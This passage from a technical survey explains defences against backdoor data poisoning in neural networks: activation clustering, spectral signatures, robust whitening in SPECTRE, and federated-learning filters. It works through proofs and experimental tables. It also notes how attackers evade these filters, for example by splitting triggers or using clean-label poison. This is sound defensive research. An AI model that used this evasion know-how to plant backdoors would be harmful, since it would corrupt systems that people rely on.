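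*PCAP-Backdoor* (2025), by contrast, reports that the method failed on poisoned network traffic. The triggered examples were spread across several clusters, and two clusters fitted the data worse than any larger number tried. Even so, the silhouette score for two clusters was 0.62, far above the threshold of 0.15 that Chen and colleagues suggested. A defender relying on that threshold would have flagged the data as poisoned but removed the wrong examples.

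Some of the disagreement may come from how researchers assemble the test data. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026), which studies attacks on networks that process streams of events, keeps every poisoned example but at most 3,000 clean ones. In one case, this raises the poison fraction in the filter's input from 10% to 16.5%. Because k-means depends strongly on that fraction, the change could make the filter succeed where it would otherwise fail.

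Chen and colleagues saw no obvious way for an attacker to evade the method within their threat model, though they called for more research. The attacker would have to make poisoned examples produce the same activations as clean ones without knowing the network's architecture or training settings. Carefully computed changes to the training images might achieve this, but the backdoor might then fail on new images unless the attacker altered those in the same way, which is far less convenient than using a sticker. *3S-Attack* (2025) takes a similar view after activation clustering detected the attack it proposes. By then, other researchers had already tested the claim with attacks that alter only the training data, and some got past the filter.

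## Spectral signatures

In 2018, Tran and colleagues proposed a method that scores each training example by its distance from the class mean along a single direction, then removes the examples with the highest scores. This avoids having to divide every class in two, as activation clustering does using k-means, which often divides a class in the wrong place when it contains little poison. Poisoned examples tend to raise the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix, which is the largest variance along any of its principal directions. Tran and colleagues call this trace a spectral signature, because a matrix's eigenvalues are known as its spectrum. They described it as a property of every backdoor attack known at the time. Later work applies the method to other kinds of data, including source code in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025).

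### From a class to a list of scores

Between training the base model and retraining, the defender repeats four steps for each label:

1. Average the representations of the n examples with that label and subtract the average from each one. The centred representations are the rows of a matrix M with n rows and d columns, where d is the number of dimensions.
2. Find the top right singular vector of M. This is the unit vector v for which the squared projections of the rows add up to the largest possible total, so it is the principal direction of the class.
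3. Give each example the score (r · v)², where r is its centred representation.
4. Remove the examples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the assumed number of poisoned examples.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, a point at the centre of the poisoned cloud scores about 32, while clean points score about 1.1 on average.

The score is squared because v and −v are both solutions, and a signed projection would give the poison the highest values with one and the lowest with the other. *SCRUB-FL* (2026), a defence for federated learning, uses the signed projection and flags examples far above the mean, which works only if v happens to point towards the poison. It also replaces the fixed number of removals with a threshold.

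One reviewer of the paper by Tran and colleagues asked whether the matrix decomposition would be too slow for large datasets. The filter needs only the first singular vector of each class, which standard iterative methods find without computing the rest. Training the network twice is likely to take far longer.

### Why the principal direction turns towards the poison

Tran and colleagues give a short proof that the method works when the clean and poisoned representations are far enough apart. Suppose a share ε of the class is poisoned. Let Δ be the difference between the mean clean and mean poisoned representations, and ‖Δ‖ its length. Let σ² be an upper bound on the variance of either group in any direction.

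The class mean lies on the line between the two group means, at a distance of ε‖Δ‖ from the clean one and (1 − ε)‖Δ‖ from the poisoned one. These offsets add to the variance of the class. Weighted by the size of each group, they contribute (1 − ε)ε²ΔΔᵀ and ε(1 − ε)²ΔΔᵀ, which add up to ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ. The covariance of the whole class is therefore:

Σ = (1 − ε)Σ_clean + εΣ_poison + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ

The matrix ΔΔᵀ is Δ multiplied by its own transpose. The last term adds ε(1 − ε)(u · Δ)² to the variance along any unit vector u. This amount is largest when u points along Δ and zero when u is perpendicular to Δ. In the two-dimensional example, the last term accounts for the whole increase in horizontal variance.

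Now compare v with Δ. Because v is the direction of greatest variance, the variance along v is at least as large as the variance along Δ, which is at least ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖². The variance along v also has an upper limit. The two groups' own variation contributes at most σ², and the gap between them contributes ε(1 − ε)(v · Δ)². Together these limits give:

(v · Δ)² ≥ ‖Δ‖² − σ²/(ε(1 − ε))

If the gap is large compared with σ, the right-hand side is close to ‖Δ‖², so v must be nearly parallel to Δ.

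Tran and colleagues' lemma assumes that ‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε and that ε is below one half. The subtracted term is then at most a third of ‖Δ‖², so v lies within about 35 degrees of the line through the two means, and the means are at least 2σ/√ε apart along v.

The last step uses Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for a distribution of any shape. At most a fraction σ²/s² of a group's examples can lie further than s from the group's mean, and this fraction equals ε when s = σ/√ε. Since the clean and poisoned means are at least 2s apart along v, a cut halfway between them is at least s from each. At most a fraction ε of each group therefore falls on the wrong side of the cut.

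The actual score measures distance from the class mean in either direction, so it does not exactly match this cut. With 5% poison or less, the class mean is close enough to the clean mean for the argument to still work. Tran and colleagues state the lemma for every ε below one half, but it can fail near that limit because the class mean is then about midway between the groups, and poisoned and clean examples get similar scores unless the gap is very large.

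The guarantee is also weaker than it may appear. In a class of 5,000 with 250 poisoned images, 5% of the clean images is about 237. If all of these scored higher than the poison, the filter's 375 removals would include only about 138 poisoned images. The definition of separability therefore does not imply Tran and colleagues' claim that removing the top ε share essentially guarantees the removal of all the poison. However, Chebyshev's inequality allows for very irregular distributions, and real ones may behave much better.

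### How large the gap has to be

The lemma's condition is equivalent to ‖Δ‖ ≥ σ√(6/ε). With 10% poison, the means must be 7.7σ apart. The required distance rises to 11σ for 5%, 24.5σ for 1% and 77σ for 0.1%. Fewer poisoned examples add less variance, so they must lie further away to have the same effect on v.

In the two-dimensional example, the lemma would require a gap of 11 units, although a gap of six already separates the clouds almost perfectly. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and much of the extra gap is required because the lemma assumes nothing about the shape of the clouds. Khaddaj and colleagues note that robust statistics often assumes a roughly Gaussian distribution, for which smaller gaps would be enough.

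The lemma describes complete distributions, but a defender has only a finite sample. For finite samples, Tran and colleagues raise the lemma's constant from 6 to 10 and require the number of examples to be at least d log n/ε times a second constant, which they do not specify. Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) tested the filter in *SPECTRE* on a similar network, with 4,096 dimensions and 5,000 images per class. With 5% poison, d log n/ε is then about 700,000 before multiplying by the second constant, so the finite-sample guarantee is unlikely to apply to CIFAR-10.

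Too few examples can also hide the poison, even when no natural direction competes with it. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) discusses a simplified version of this problem called a spike model, in which the covariance is the identity plus βuuᵀ for some unit vector u. Whether a sample's eigenvalues reveal the extra variance β changes abruptly at a critical value of β. This change is called the BBP phase transition, after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché. For Gaussian data the critical value is √(d/n), or about 0.9 with the dimensions that Hayase and colleagues report. Below it, random variation in the sample produces eigenvalues as large as the spike's.

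For the poison, β corresponds to ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖²/σ². With 5% poison, the two means must be about 4.4σ apart to reach the critical value. This is only a rough guide, because real representations vary much more in some directions than in others.

### Planes labelled "bird"

Tran and colleagues published enough measurements to check the lemma against an experiment, but their paper does not include this check or the arithmetic below.

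In one experiment, images of planes carrying a trigger were labelled as birds and added to the bird class, which moved the class's mean representation by 6.194. This shift equals ε‖Δ‖, where ε is the poisoned fraction of the class and Δ is the difference between the poisoned and clean means. Assuming 500 of the 5,500 images are planes, ε is 1/11, so ‖Δ‖ is about 68 and ‖Δ‖² is about 4,600.

The largest singular value for the birds alone was 1,194. If this is a singular value of the centred matrix M, the variance along the birds' principal direction is 1,194² / 5,000, or about 285. Since σ² bounds the variance in every direction, it must be at least 285. The lemma then requires ‖Δ‖² to be at least 6 × 285 × 11, or about 18,800, which is four times the actual value.

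The same calculation for cars labelled "cat", again assuming 500 poisoned images, gives a similar result:

| | Planes labelled "bird" | Cars labelled "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in the class mean | 6.194 | 7.343 |
| Squared gap between the group means, ‖Δ‖² | 4,600 | 6,500 |
| Largest variance in the clean class | 285 | 207 |
| Squared gap that the lemma requires | 18,800 | 13,700 |
| Variance added by the gap, ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² | 384 | 539 |

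The paper's text attributes the singular values to the matrix of centred representations, as assumed here, but the table's caption attributes them to the covariance matrix. If the caption is right, σ² is at least 1,194 for the birds and the lemma requires about 78,800, so the experiment falls even further short of the requirement.

The guarantee covers neither experiment, yet the filter worked. It missed at most seven of the 500 poisoned images in the bird class. This is probably because the gap adds a variance of 384 along Δ (last row of the table), which is more than the birds' largest natural variance of 285, so the direction of greatest variance turns towards the planes. The singular values after poisoning support this. The largest, 1,613, corresponds to a variance of 473, and the second largest, 1,207, to a variance of 265, which is close to what the birds' own principal direction should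 contribute once they make up ten elevenths of the class.

The filter therefore succeeds only if the poison adds enough variance to exceed the natural variation in the class. This requirement is much weaker than the lemma's, but a defender can't check it without knowing which examples are poisoned.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Tran and colleagues tested eight pairs of source and target classes, choosing four by hand and four at random. The trigger was either a single pixel, an X shape or an L shape, usually with a random colour and position. They added 250 or 500 poisoned images to a target class of 5,000. They took the representations from the second-to-last residual unit of a ResNet, a common type of image classifier.

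Each row of the table below describes one training run. The last column gives the attack success rate for a network trained on clean data.

| Target class | Poisoned images | Missed by the filter | Attack success before | Attack success after | Clean network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 250 | 57 | 74.2% | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Bird | 500 | 7 | 89.8% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Cat | 250 | 24 | 83.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
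| Cat | 500 | 0 | 92.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Frog | 250 | 10 | 88.8% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Horse | 250 | 0 | 99.8% | 1.0% | 0.8% |

One pass of the filter removed every poisoned image in 20 of the 36 ResNet runs and left at most 57 in each of the others. After retraining, the attack success rate was never more than 1.5 percentage points above that of a clean network. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed between 92% and 93%.

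The filter worked best against successful attacks. In the runs with 250 poisoned images, it missed at most one when the attack had succeeded more than 90% of the time, but missed more in some runs with weaker attacks. This fits the idea that the separation between poisoned and clean images grows as the network learns the trigger.

A reviewer noticed that the paper by Tran and colleagues is inconsistent about these weaker attacks. It presents 250 poisoned images as enough for a successful attack, but later explains that 250 did not fully plant the backdoor in its two illustrated examples, which needed 500.

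Tran and colleagues also tested a VGG network, an older design without residual units. They report only runs with 500 poisoned images, because 250 were often too few to plant the backdoor. The filter missed between 0 and 23 poisoned images per run, and attack success after retraining was again close to that of a clean network.

Reviewers were also concerned about classes with natural subgroups. In a class such as "mammals", the principal direction could follow the difference between bears, dogs and cats. In the published paper, Tran and colleagues tested this kind of case by merging cats and dogs into one "pets" class. They labelled cars with a trigger as pets in eight runs and pets with a trigger as cars in another eight. The filter removed all the poison from the pets class and missed at most six poisoned images in the car class. Attack success fell from at least 89.8% to at most 0.3%.

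This is a fairly mild test, because cats and dogs look alike and, as with the merged digits, nothing in training requires the network to separate them. One reviewer was still unconvinced after the authors replied, because the experiments included neither harmless outliers nor classes with strongly distinct subgroups. The reviewer also objected that the paper did not consider how an attacker might try to evade the filter.

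### Norms, random directions and raw pixels

Tran and colleagues compared three scores on 5,000 clean and 500 poisoned images: the length of the representation, its projection on a random vector, and its projection on the top singular vector. Only the last, which requires the decomposition, separated the two groups clearly. Lengths differed somewhat between the groups but overlapped heavily, and the random projection did not separate them adequately either.

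Random directions are weak because projecting on one in effect compares the gap between the means with the variation in all directions combined. On average, the squared gap along a random unit vector is ‖Δ‖²/d, and the variance is the total variance of the class divided by d. Projecting on Δ, or on a vector close to it, compares the gap with the variation in only that direction.

Natural variation probably also explains why the scores fail on raw pixels. Images of birds differ in thousands of pixels, and a trigger that changes a single pixel adds little to that variation. Data augmentation would have moved the trigger around, but turning it off did not help. Tran and colleagues also tried robust training methods designed for attacks that reduce overall accuracy, but these could not reliably detect the backdoor poison.

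### When the number of poisoned examples is unknown

The filter does not test whether a class is poisoned, and the defender has to supply the assumed number of poisoned examples. Chan and Ong (2019), in *Poison as a Cure*, object that this requires knowing the poison fraction and the target class. The algorithm actually needs only an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples and can run on every class, but a high limit makes it discard many clean images.

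Setting the limit too low can leave the backdoor in place. If a defender assumes 250 poisoned images when there are 500, the filter removes 375 images from the target class and leaves at least 125 poisoned ones. In a test by Hayase and colleagues, an attack using 125 images with a one-pixel trigger succeeded 62.7% of the time.

Chan and Ong apply the same kind of decomposition to gradients, which measure how the model's loss responds to small changes in each pixel. They then cluster the projections instead of removing a preset share of the examples.

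### When clean images vary more than the poison

Hayase and colleagues reran the filter on CIFAR-10 with trucks labelled "deer". It failed in most settings, even though they set the number of removals from the true number of poisoned images and identified the target class beforehand, which gave them more information than a defender would normally have.

| Trigger | Poisoned images | Removed | Attack success before | Attack success after |
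|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 471 | 94.2% | 0.4% |
| One pixel | 250 | 103 | 89.0% | 88.0% |
| One pixel | 125 | 0 | 62.7% | 83.4% |
| Periodic pattern | 500 | 19 | 97.5% | 97.6% |
| Two separate pixels | 500 | 172 | 98.7% | 91.4% |
| Three separate pixels | 500 | 147 | 99.0% | 97.0% |

With 125 poisoned images, the filter removed only clean images, and the attack's success rate rose. Those removals barely changed the fraction of images that were poisoned, so much of the rise may be variation between training runs.

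The results for 250 one-pixel poisons are much worse than those of Tran and colleagues, who never missed more than 57. The choice of classes may explain part of the difference, since Tran and colleagues did not test trucks labelled "deer". Hayase and colleagues also tried nine other class pairs with 500 one-pixel poisons. The filter removed between 195 and 491 of them, and attack success after retraining remained above 35% for six of the nine pairs. The filter therefore seems less effective than the original experiments suggested, even against one of the simplest triggers.

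Hayase and colleagues attribute the failures to natural variation. The poison was often separable, but the top singular vector followed a larger difference among the deer images. The clearest case is the periodic pattern, a regular wave of brightness across the image. The network learned it almost perfectly, yet the filter removed fewer than 4% of the poisoned images. A trigger can therefore strongly affect the model's predictions without causing a large variance in its representations.

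An attacker can make this failure more likely by using several triggers. In the two-pixel attack, half the poisoned images have one altered pixel and the other half have a different one. If the two pixels shift the representations equally far in perpendicular directions, each direction gains only about half the variance that a single trigger would add with the same total amount of poison. With m such triggers, each direction gains roughly 1/m as much. Because the filter examines only one direction, natural variation is then more likely to dominate that direction.

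Splitting the trigger does little to weaken the attack. When Hayase and colleagues put both pixels on the test images, the attack success rate was 98.7%, up from 83.0% with one pixel. To address these failures, they estimate the covariance of the clean images with robust methods and rescale the representations before scoring them.

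## Robust covariance estimation and SPECTRE

The spectral filter fails when the poison varies less along its own direction than clean images vary along another. A defender who knew the mean and covariance of the clean images could correct for this by rescaling the representations, but the defender has to estimate both from data that also contains the poison.

Robust statistics has long studied how to estimate the mean and covariance of an unknown distribution after an adversary replaces a share ε of the sampled points with arbitrary values. For Gaussian data, *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2016) gave the first efficient algorithms whose error does not grow with the number of dimensions. The paper's adversary is stronger than a typical data poisoner because it sees all the points before choosing which to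 replace and with what, and it has unlimited computing power.

### Why the median is not enough

In one dimension, the median is a good estimate of the center because a few extreme values barely move it. The obvious extension to d dimensions is to take the median of each coordinate separately.

Suppose the clean points are Gaussian with a mean of zero and a variance of 1 in every direction, and 5% of all points are poison placed at (1, 1, …, 1). In each coordinate the poison lies above the median, which moves up until 52.6% of the clean points are below it, a shift of only 0.066. But every coordinate shifts by this amount, so the estimate is 0.066√d from the true mean.

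| Dimensions | Error of the median | Error of the mean | Variance along the diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 5.7 |
| 4,096 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 195.5 |

The ordinary mean does slightly better than the median here, but its error grows at the same rate. Discarding unusually long vectors would not help either, because with 4,096 dimensions the poisoned points and a typical clean point both have a length of 64. Looking at variance, shown in the last column, may work better. Along the diagonal, the line from the origin through the poison, the clean points have a variance of 1 and the whole set has 195.5.

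### Removing the points that inflate the variance

Diakonikolas and colleagues based their filter on this effect. A small share of points can move the mean a long way only if many of them lie far out in some direction, and then they also raise the variance there. If the clean data has a variance of 1 in every direction, the filter works as follows:

1. Compute the mean and covariance of the current points.
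2. Find the direction of greatest variance. If the variance there is close to 1, stop and return the current mean.
3. Otherwise, measure how far each point lies from the mean along that direction, and find a distance beyond which there are many more points than clean data would produce.
4. Remove the points beyond that distance and go back to the first step.

The filter can stop when the variance is small because a small variance limits how far the added points can shift the mean. Suppose they make up 5% of the data and shift the mean by s. Their mean then lies 20s from the clean mean, which adds 0.05 × 0.95 × (20s)², or 19s², to the variance in the direction of the shift. The clean points contribute 0.95, so if the total is at most 1.1, s is at most about 0.09, whether the data has two dimensions or 4,096.

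Outliers that the filter misses do little harm to the estimate of the mean, but they might still be enough to plant a backdoor. A defence against backdoors therefore needs a further step that uses the estimates to find individual poisoned examples.

### What the guarantees assume

*Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2017) reduced the amount of data the theory requires and tested the filter in experiments. It proved three guarantees, each holding with probability at least 90%. The table omits constant factors, and its last column also omits logarithmic factors.

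| Assumption about the clean data | Estimated quantity | Error | Points needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Gaussian, with a variance of 1 in every direction | Mean | ε√log(1/ε) | d/ε² |
| Variance of at most σ² in every direction | Mean | σ√ε | d/ε |
| Gaussian with a mean of zero | Covariance | ε log(1/ε) | d²/ε² |

A sub-Gaussian distribution has extreme values that are about as rare as a Gaussian's, or rarer. The second guarantee assumes much less about the clean data and gives a larger error. With 5% poison and σ = 1, the error terms for the mean are about 0.09 in the first row and 0.22 in the second.

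Estimating an unknown covariance needs a different test, because a large variance in some direction may be a property of the clean data. The filter therefore uses the variance of the squared distances from the mean, which is 2v² for a Gaussian with variance v in that direction. A small, distant group raises this variance well above 2v², while a cloud that is merely wide does not. In the earlier example with the round clean cloud, the horizontal variance of 2.7 would imply a variance of about 15 for the squares, but the actual value is about 59. The algorithm searches over all quadratic functions of the coordinates for the one with the most excess variance, and removes the points where that function is extreme.

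A direct implementation of the filter removed no outliers in many realistic settings because its thresholds were too conservative. Diakonikolas and colleagues had to add a search that adjusts the threshold until the filter removes between 0.5 and 1.5 times the expected share of outliers. In simulations with 10% outliers and 100 to 400 dimensions, the filter then estimated the mean almost as accurately as averaging only the clean points would. The errors of the ordinary mean and the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to the data) grew with the dimension.

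They also tried the covariance filter on genetic data from 1,387 Europeans, to which they had added noise. It removed most of the noise, but also some of the real data, particularly from people from Eastern Europe and Turkey. Only four people in the data came from Turkey, so the filter had little basis for distinguishing them from outliers. It could similarly remove rare kinds of clean image from a training set.

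### The steps of SPECTRE

SPECTRE, the defence proposed by Hayase and colleagues, uses these estimators to rescale the representations of the base model. Once it has settled on a class to filter, it proceeds as follows:

1. It centres the representations of that class and keeps only their coordinates along the top k principal directions.
2. It estimates the mean μ̂ and covariance Σ̂ of the clean images in those k dimensions with the robust filters.
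3. It whitens every representation h by computing Σ̂^(−1/2)(h − μ̂). If the estimates are good, the clean images now have a variance of about 1 in every direction.
4. It gives each image a quantum entropy score, explained below.
5. It removes the images with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the assumed number of poisoned images, and the defender retrains.

SPECTRE reduces the dimension first because robust covariance estimation needs on the order of d²/ε² samples. With 4,096 dimensions and 5% poison, that is 6.7 billion, and a CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 images. Reducing the representations to 20 dimensions lowers the requirement to 160,000, still far more than the images available. The guarantee therefore does not cover SPECTRE's experiments, even ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

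The covariance filter is designed for data with a mean of zero, so SPECTRE pairs up the images and works with their differences, in which the unknown mean cancels out. This makes the estimation harder because a difference is contaminated if either image is poisoned. If 5% of the images are poisoned, almost 10% of the pairs are contaminated.

### An example where only robust whitening works

The stretched cloud from the first section shows what whitening does. The clean images have a variance of 1 horizontally and 4 vertically. The poison makes up 5% of the class and forms a round cloud with a variance of 1, centred six units to the right. The table compares three versions of the data. The scores are squared distances from the clean mean along the top direction, averaged over each group.

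| Representations | Horizontal variance | Vertical variance | Top direction | Clean score | Poisoned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not whitened | 2.71 | 3.85 | Vertical | 4 | 1 |
| Whitened with the covariance of the whole class | 1 | 1 | None | – | – |
| Whitened with the clean covariance | 2.71 | 0.96 | Horizontal | 1 | 37 |

Without whitening, the poisoned images score lower than the clean ones, so the filter would remove mostly clean images. Whitening with the clean covariance, which here just divides the vertical coordinates by two, makes the poisoned images obvious.

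Whitening with the ordinary covariance of the class fails because it makes the variance equal to 1 in every direction, including the one the poison had stretched, which leaves no top direction. The defender could still use the squared length of each whitened vector, which averages about 12.6 for the poison and 1.4 for the clean images. But distant poison also inflates the covariance used to rescale it, so with 5% poison, the gap between the groups can add at most 19 to the squared length, however far away the poison lies. In 100 dimensions, if the clean images are Gaussian, their squared lengths average around 100 with a standard deviation of 14, so an extra 19 would be easy to miss.

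### Quantum entropy scores

After robust whitening, the defender could score images by their squared length or by their squared projection on the top direction. Squared length works best if the poison is unusual in many directions, and the projection if it is unusual in one. Hayase and colleagues use a score that lies between the two:

τ = h̃ᵀQh̃ / Tr(Q), where Q = exp(α(Σ̃ − I)/(‖Σ̃‖ − 1))

Here h̃ is the whitened representation, Σ̃ is the covariance of all the whitened representations, including the poisoned ones, and ‖Σ̃‖ is its largest eigenvalue. I is the identity matrix, and Tr(Q) is the sum of the diagonal entries of Q. The name comes from the quantum entropy term in the optimisation problem that Q/Tr(Q) solves.

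The score is a weighted average of the squared coordinates along the principal directions. A direction with variance λ has a weight of exp(α(λ − 1)/(‖Σ̃‖ − 1)), so the top direction has a weight of e^α, and a direction with variance 1, as expected of clean data, has a weight of 1. At α = 0 all the weights are equal and the score is the squared length divided by k. As α approaches infinity, the score approaches the squared projection onto the top direction. Hayase and colleagues set α to 4 throughout, which gives the top direction about 55 times the weight of a direction with variance 1.

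Both limits failed in some tests on CIFAR-10. The attacks used one, two or three separate pixels as triggers, and the table gives the number of poisoned images the filter missed.

| Attack | Squared length (α = 0) | α = 4 | Squared projection (α = ∞) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel, 500 poisoned images | 3 | 0 | 118 |
| Two pixels, 250 poisoned images | 69 | 30 | 97 |
| Three pixels, 62 poisoned images | 22 | 5 | 5 |

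In the one-pixel attack, the poisoned images varied a lot in many directions, and the top direction was 35.7 degrees away from the line between the two group means. In the three-pixel attack with 62 images, the poison stood out along a single direction, and squared length diluted this signal by adding the variation in all the other directions.

### Choosing the dimension and the class

If the number of dimensions k is too small, the k directions may not include the one that separates the poisoned images from the clean ones. If k is too large, they include directions in which the clean images have many extreme values, which mislead the robust estimator. No single value worked for every attack. k had to be at most 55 for one clean-label attack with 500 poisoned images, and at least 85 for a two-pixel attack with 31.

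SPECTRE therefore tries each value of k up to a maximum. For each one, it runs the filter and computes the covariance of the remaining images. It then uses that covariance to whiten the whole class, including the removed images, and averages the quantum entropy scores. It keeps the value of k with the highest average. If the removed images were poison, the remaining ones give a good estimate of the clean covariance, and whitening with that estimate gives the poison very high scores.

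| Choice of k | Poison removed on average | Poison removed in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Always 20 | 76.5% | 0% |
| Always 100 | 86.8% | 4.0% |
| SPECTRE's choice | 98.2% | 87.1% |
| Best choice in hindsight | 98.6% | 90.3% |

The same average identifies the target class. SPECTRE repeats the search for every class and filters only the one with the highest value. This identified the correct class in every experiment where the attack had succeeded more than 33% of the time. Filtering one class keeps a lot of clean data that the filter of Tran and colleagues would discard, since their filter removes as many images from every class as SPECTRE removes in total. But SPECTRE always selects exactly one class, so it cannot show that a dataset is clean, and if an attack has two target classes, at least one goes unfiltered.

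The defender must also supply an assumed number of poisoned images, which Hayase and colleagues set to the true value. In three of the pixel attacks, they found that removing more images than were poisoned hardly changed the share of poison removed. That test varied only the number of removals, so it does not show how well the robust estimator works when the defender gives it the wrong poison fraction.

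### Results by attack and poison count

The main experiments use altered pictures of trucks labeled as deer, the setting where the plain spectral filter mostly failed. The clean-label attacks, from Turner and colleagues, instead alter pictures of deer, using either small computed perturbations or a generative network. The table shows how many poisoned images SPECTRE removed.

| Attack | 500 poisoned | 250 poisoned | 125 poisoned | 62 poisoned | 31 poisoned |
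|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 249 | 122 | 59 | 30 |
| Two pixels | 495 | 237 | 118 | 59 | 25 |
| Three pixels | 486 | 241 | 122 | 57 | 0 |
| One periodic pattern | 493 | 249 | 123 | 62 | 28 |
| Two periodic patterns | 499 | 248 | 124 | 61 | 0 |
| Clean-label, perturbations | 500 | 250 | 125 | 62 | 31 |
| Clean-label, generative network | 500 | 250 | 125 | 62 | 0 |

In the pixel and periodic attacks with 62 or more poisoned images, the attack success rate after retraining was at most 0.4%. SPECTRE found none of the poisoned images in three attacks that used 31, but those attacks had succeeded less than 6% of the time before retraining. It also found none in the attacks that used 15, which barely worked. For the clean-label attacks, Hayase and colleagues counted the removed images but did not retrain. All these results come from one training run per setting.

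SPECTRE's advantage is largest when the attack is strong but few images are poisoned. In one case, an attack that added a periodic pattern to 62 training images succeeded 74.4% of the time. SPECTRE removed all 62 poisoned images, while the plain spectral filter removed none.

An ablation supports the whitening explanation. All three versions in this table reduce the dimension and use quantum entropy scores.

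| Attack | No whitening | Ordinary whitening | Robust whitening |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel, 125 poisoned images | 0 | 51 | 124 |
| Three pixels, 500 poisoned images | 153 | 336 | 490 |
| One periodic pattern, 500 poisoned images | 19 | 421 | 493 |
| Two periodic patterns, 500 poisoned images | 457 | 407 | 493 |
| Clean-label, perturbations, 125 poisoned images | 1 | 125 | 125 |

Ordinary whitening usually helped, though in one case it did worse than none. Against the clean-label attack, it worked as well as robust whitening.

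SPECTRE was less reliable on other pairs of classes. With a one-pixel trigger, it still removed at least 493 of 500 or 118 of 125 poisoned images in all nine of the other pairs. With three pixels, the results varied widely:

| Source and target | Poisoned images | Removed | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars labelled "horse" | 500 | 498 | 98.6% | 0.0% |
| Planes labelled "truck" | 500 | 374 | 99.5% | 57.6% |
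| Frogs labelled "bird" | 500 | 300 | 98.4% | 4.8% |
| Deer labelled "car" | 125 | 0 | 53.6% | 34.6% |
| Dogs labelled "cat" | 125 | 1 | 53.3% | 66.8% |

Hayase and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that when SPECTRE does poorly, the network has merged poisoned and clean representations before the layer that SPECTRE examines. If they are right, a better covariance estimate would not help, and the defender would have to look at an earlier layer. The number of poisoned examples removed also does not reliably predict whether the attack will still work. SPECTRE missed 200 poisoned examples in the frog attack and only 126 in the plane attack, yet afterward the frog attack almost never worked, while the plane attack still worked more than half the time.

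### Cost

Running the study's three defences, including SPECTRE, took about 200 CPU core-hours, and training and retraining the networks took about 100 GPU hours. The covariance filter is the most computationally demanding part of SPECTRE. A direct implementation stores a matrix with k⁴ entries, or 100 million when k is 100, and the search over dimensions and classes runs the filter many times. Hayase and colleagues avoided building the matrix by computing only its products with individual vectors, which made the filter several orders of magnitude faster.

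### A theory of robust whitening

In *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*, Wang, Hayase and colleagues (2022) gave what they describe as the first theoretical justification for this kind of defence. Each point in their federated setting is the average representation of one client's examples with the target label, but the analysis also applies to single images.

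They assume that the clean and poisoned points come from two Gaussian distributions. After whitening with the true clean covariance, the poison must have a variance below 1 in every direction, so it has to be more tightly packed than the clean data. Let ρ be the distance between the two means after this whitening, and ξ an upper bound on the variance of the whitened poison. Their theorem says that if ε is small and

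ρ ≥ c√(log(1/ε) + ξ),

then filtering reduces the poisoned share from ε to at most a constant times ε^m, with a probability of 90%. The defender can pick any exponent m, but a larger one requires a larger constant c. With m = 3, a poisoned share of 5% would fall to 0.0125% times a constant that the theorem does not specify.

The proof follows the logic of the two-dimensional example. Robust estimation makes the whitened clean covariance nearly the identity, so the gap between the clean and poisoned means dominates the remaining extra variance, and the top direction points almost directly toward the poisoned examples. Along that direction, the clean points follow a standard Gaussian, so few of them lie more than about √log(1/ε) from their mean, while most of the poisoned points lie farther out.

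As poison becomes rarer, the gap required by the condition grows much more slowly than the gap required by Tran and colleagues' lemma. When the poisoned fraction ε falls from 5% to 0.1%, the lemma's required gap grows sevenfold, while √log(1/ε) rises only from 1.7 to 2.6. Part of the improvement comes from assuming Gaussian data, and part from measuring the gap relative to the clean data's variation in the direction of the gap instead of its largest variation in any direction.

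However, the theorem does not match the experiments closely. It requires on the order of d²/ε³ points. For d = 32, which Wang and colleagues used when they ran SPECTRE as a baseline, and a poisoned share of ε = 15%, that is about 300,000 points, but their server saw 50 clients per round. The proof also covers only the squared projection, which is the limit of the score at α = ∞, while SPECTRE uses α = 4. Finally, the assumption that the poison is tightly packed seems to fail for the one-pixel attack with 500 poisoned images. The poison varied strongly in many directions, and the squared projection missed 118 of those images.

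Wang and colleagues also construct a case in which the theorem's conditions hold but simpler filters fail. The clean points have the same large variance in every direction except one, where it is small. All the poison sits at a single point along that low-variance direction. A filter that skips whitening uses one of the high-variance directions, along which the poison lies close to the centre. It therefore removes only clean points, and the poisoned share goes up. Whitening with the ordinary covariance gives all directions equal variance, so the top direction is in effect random, and in high dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to the poison. This second failure also concerns the squared projection, so it does not contradict the experiments above, in which ordinary whitening with α = 4 removed some of the poison.

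### Poison that builds up over repeated rounds

In federated learning, the server often keeps updating the same model as new data arrives, so a filter has to work in every round. Wang and colleagues found that the small amount of poison the filter misses in each round accumulates, and they call this effect backdoor leakage. They gave 3% of the clients poisoned handwritten digits and trained for 12,000 rounds. The attack success rate eventually approached 100% under every existing defence they tried, although it rose most slowly with SPECTRE.

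Their remedy is to train two models. The first learns from all the clients, and its prediction is final unless it assigns an input to the target class, in which case the second model decides. The second model learns only from clients that pass the SPECTRE filter, and the server stops its training early, before it can learn the backdoor from the remaining poison. When the data changes, the server retrains the second model from scratch.

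With 15% malicious clients, the attack success rate under SPECTRE alone was 99.0% on the digits and 75.8% on CIFAR-10. The two-model system reduced these rates to 0.7% and 1.4%. With 45% malicious clients, the rates under the two-model system were 5.0% and 18.7%.

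## Statistical decomposition and feature correlations: SCAn and Beatrix

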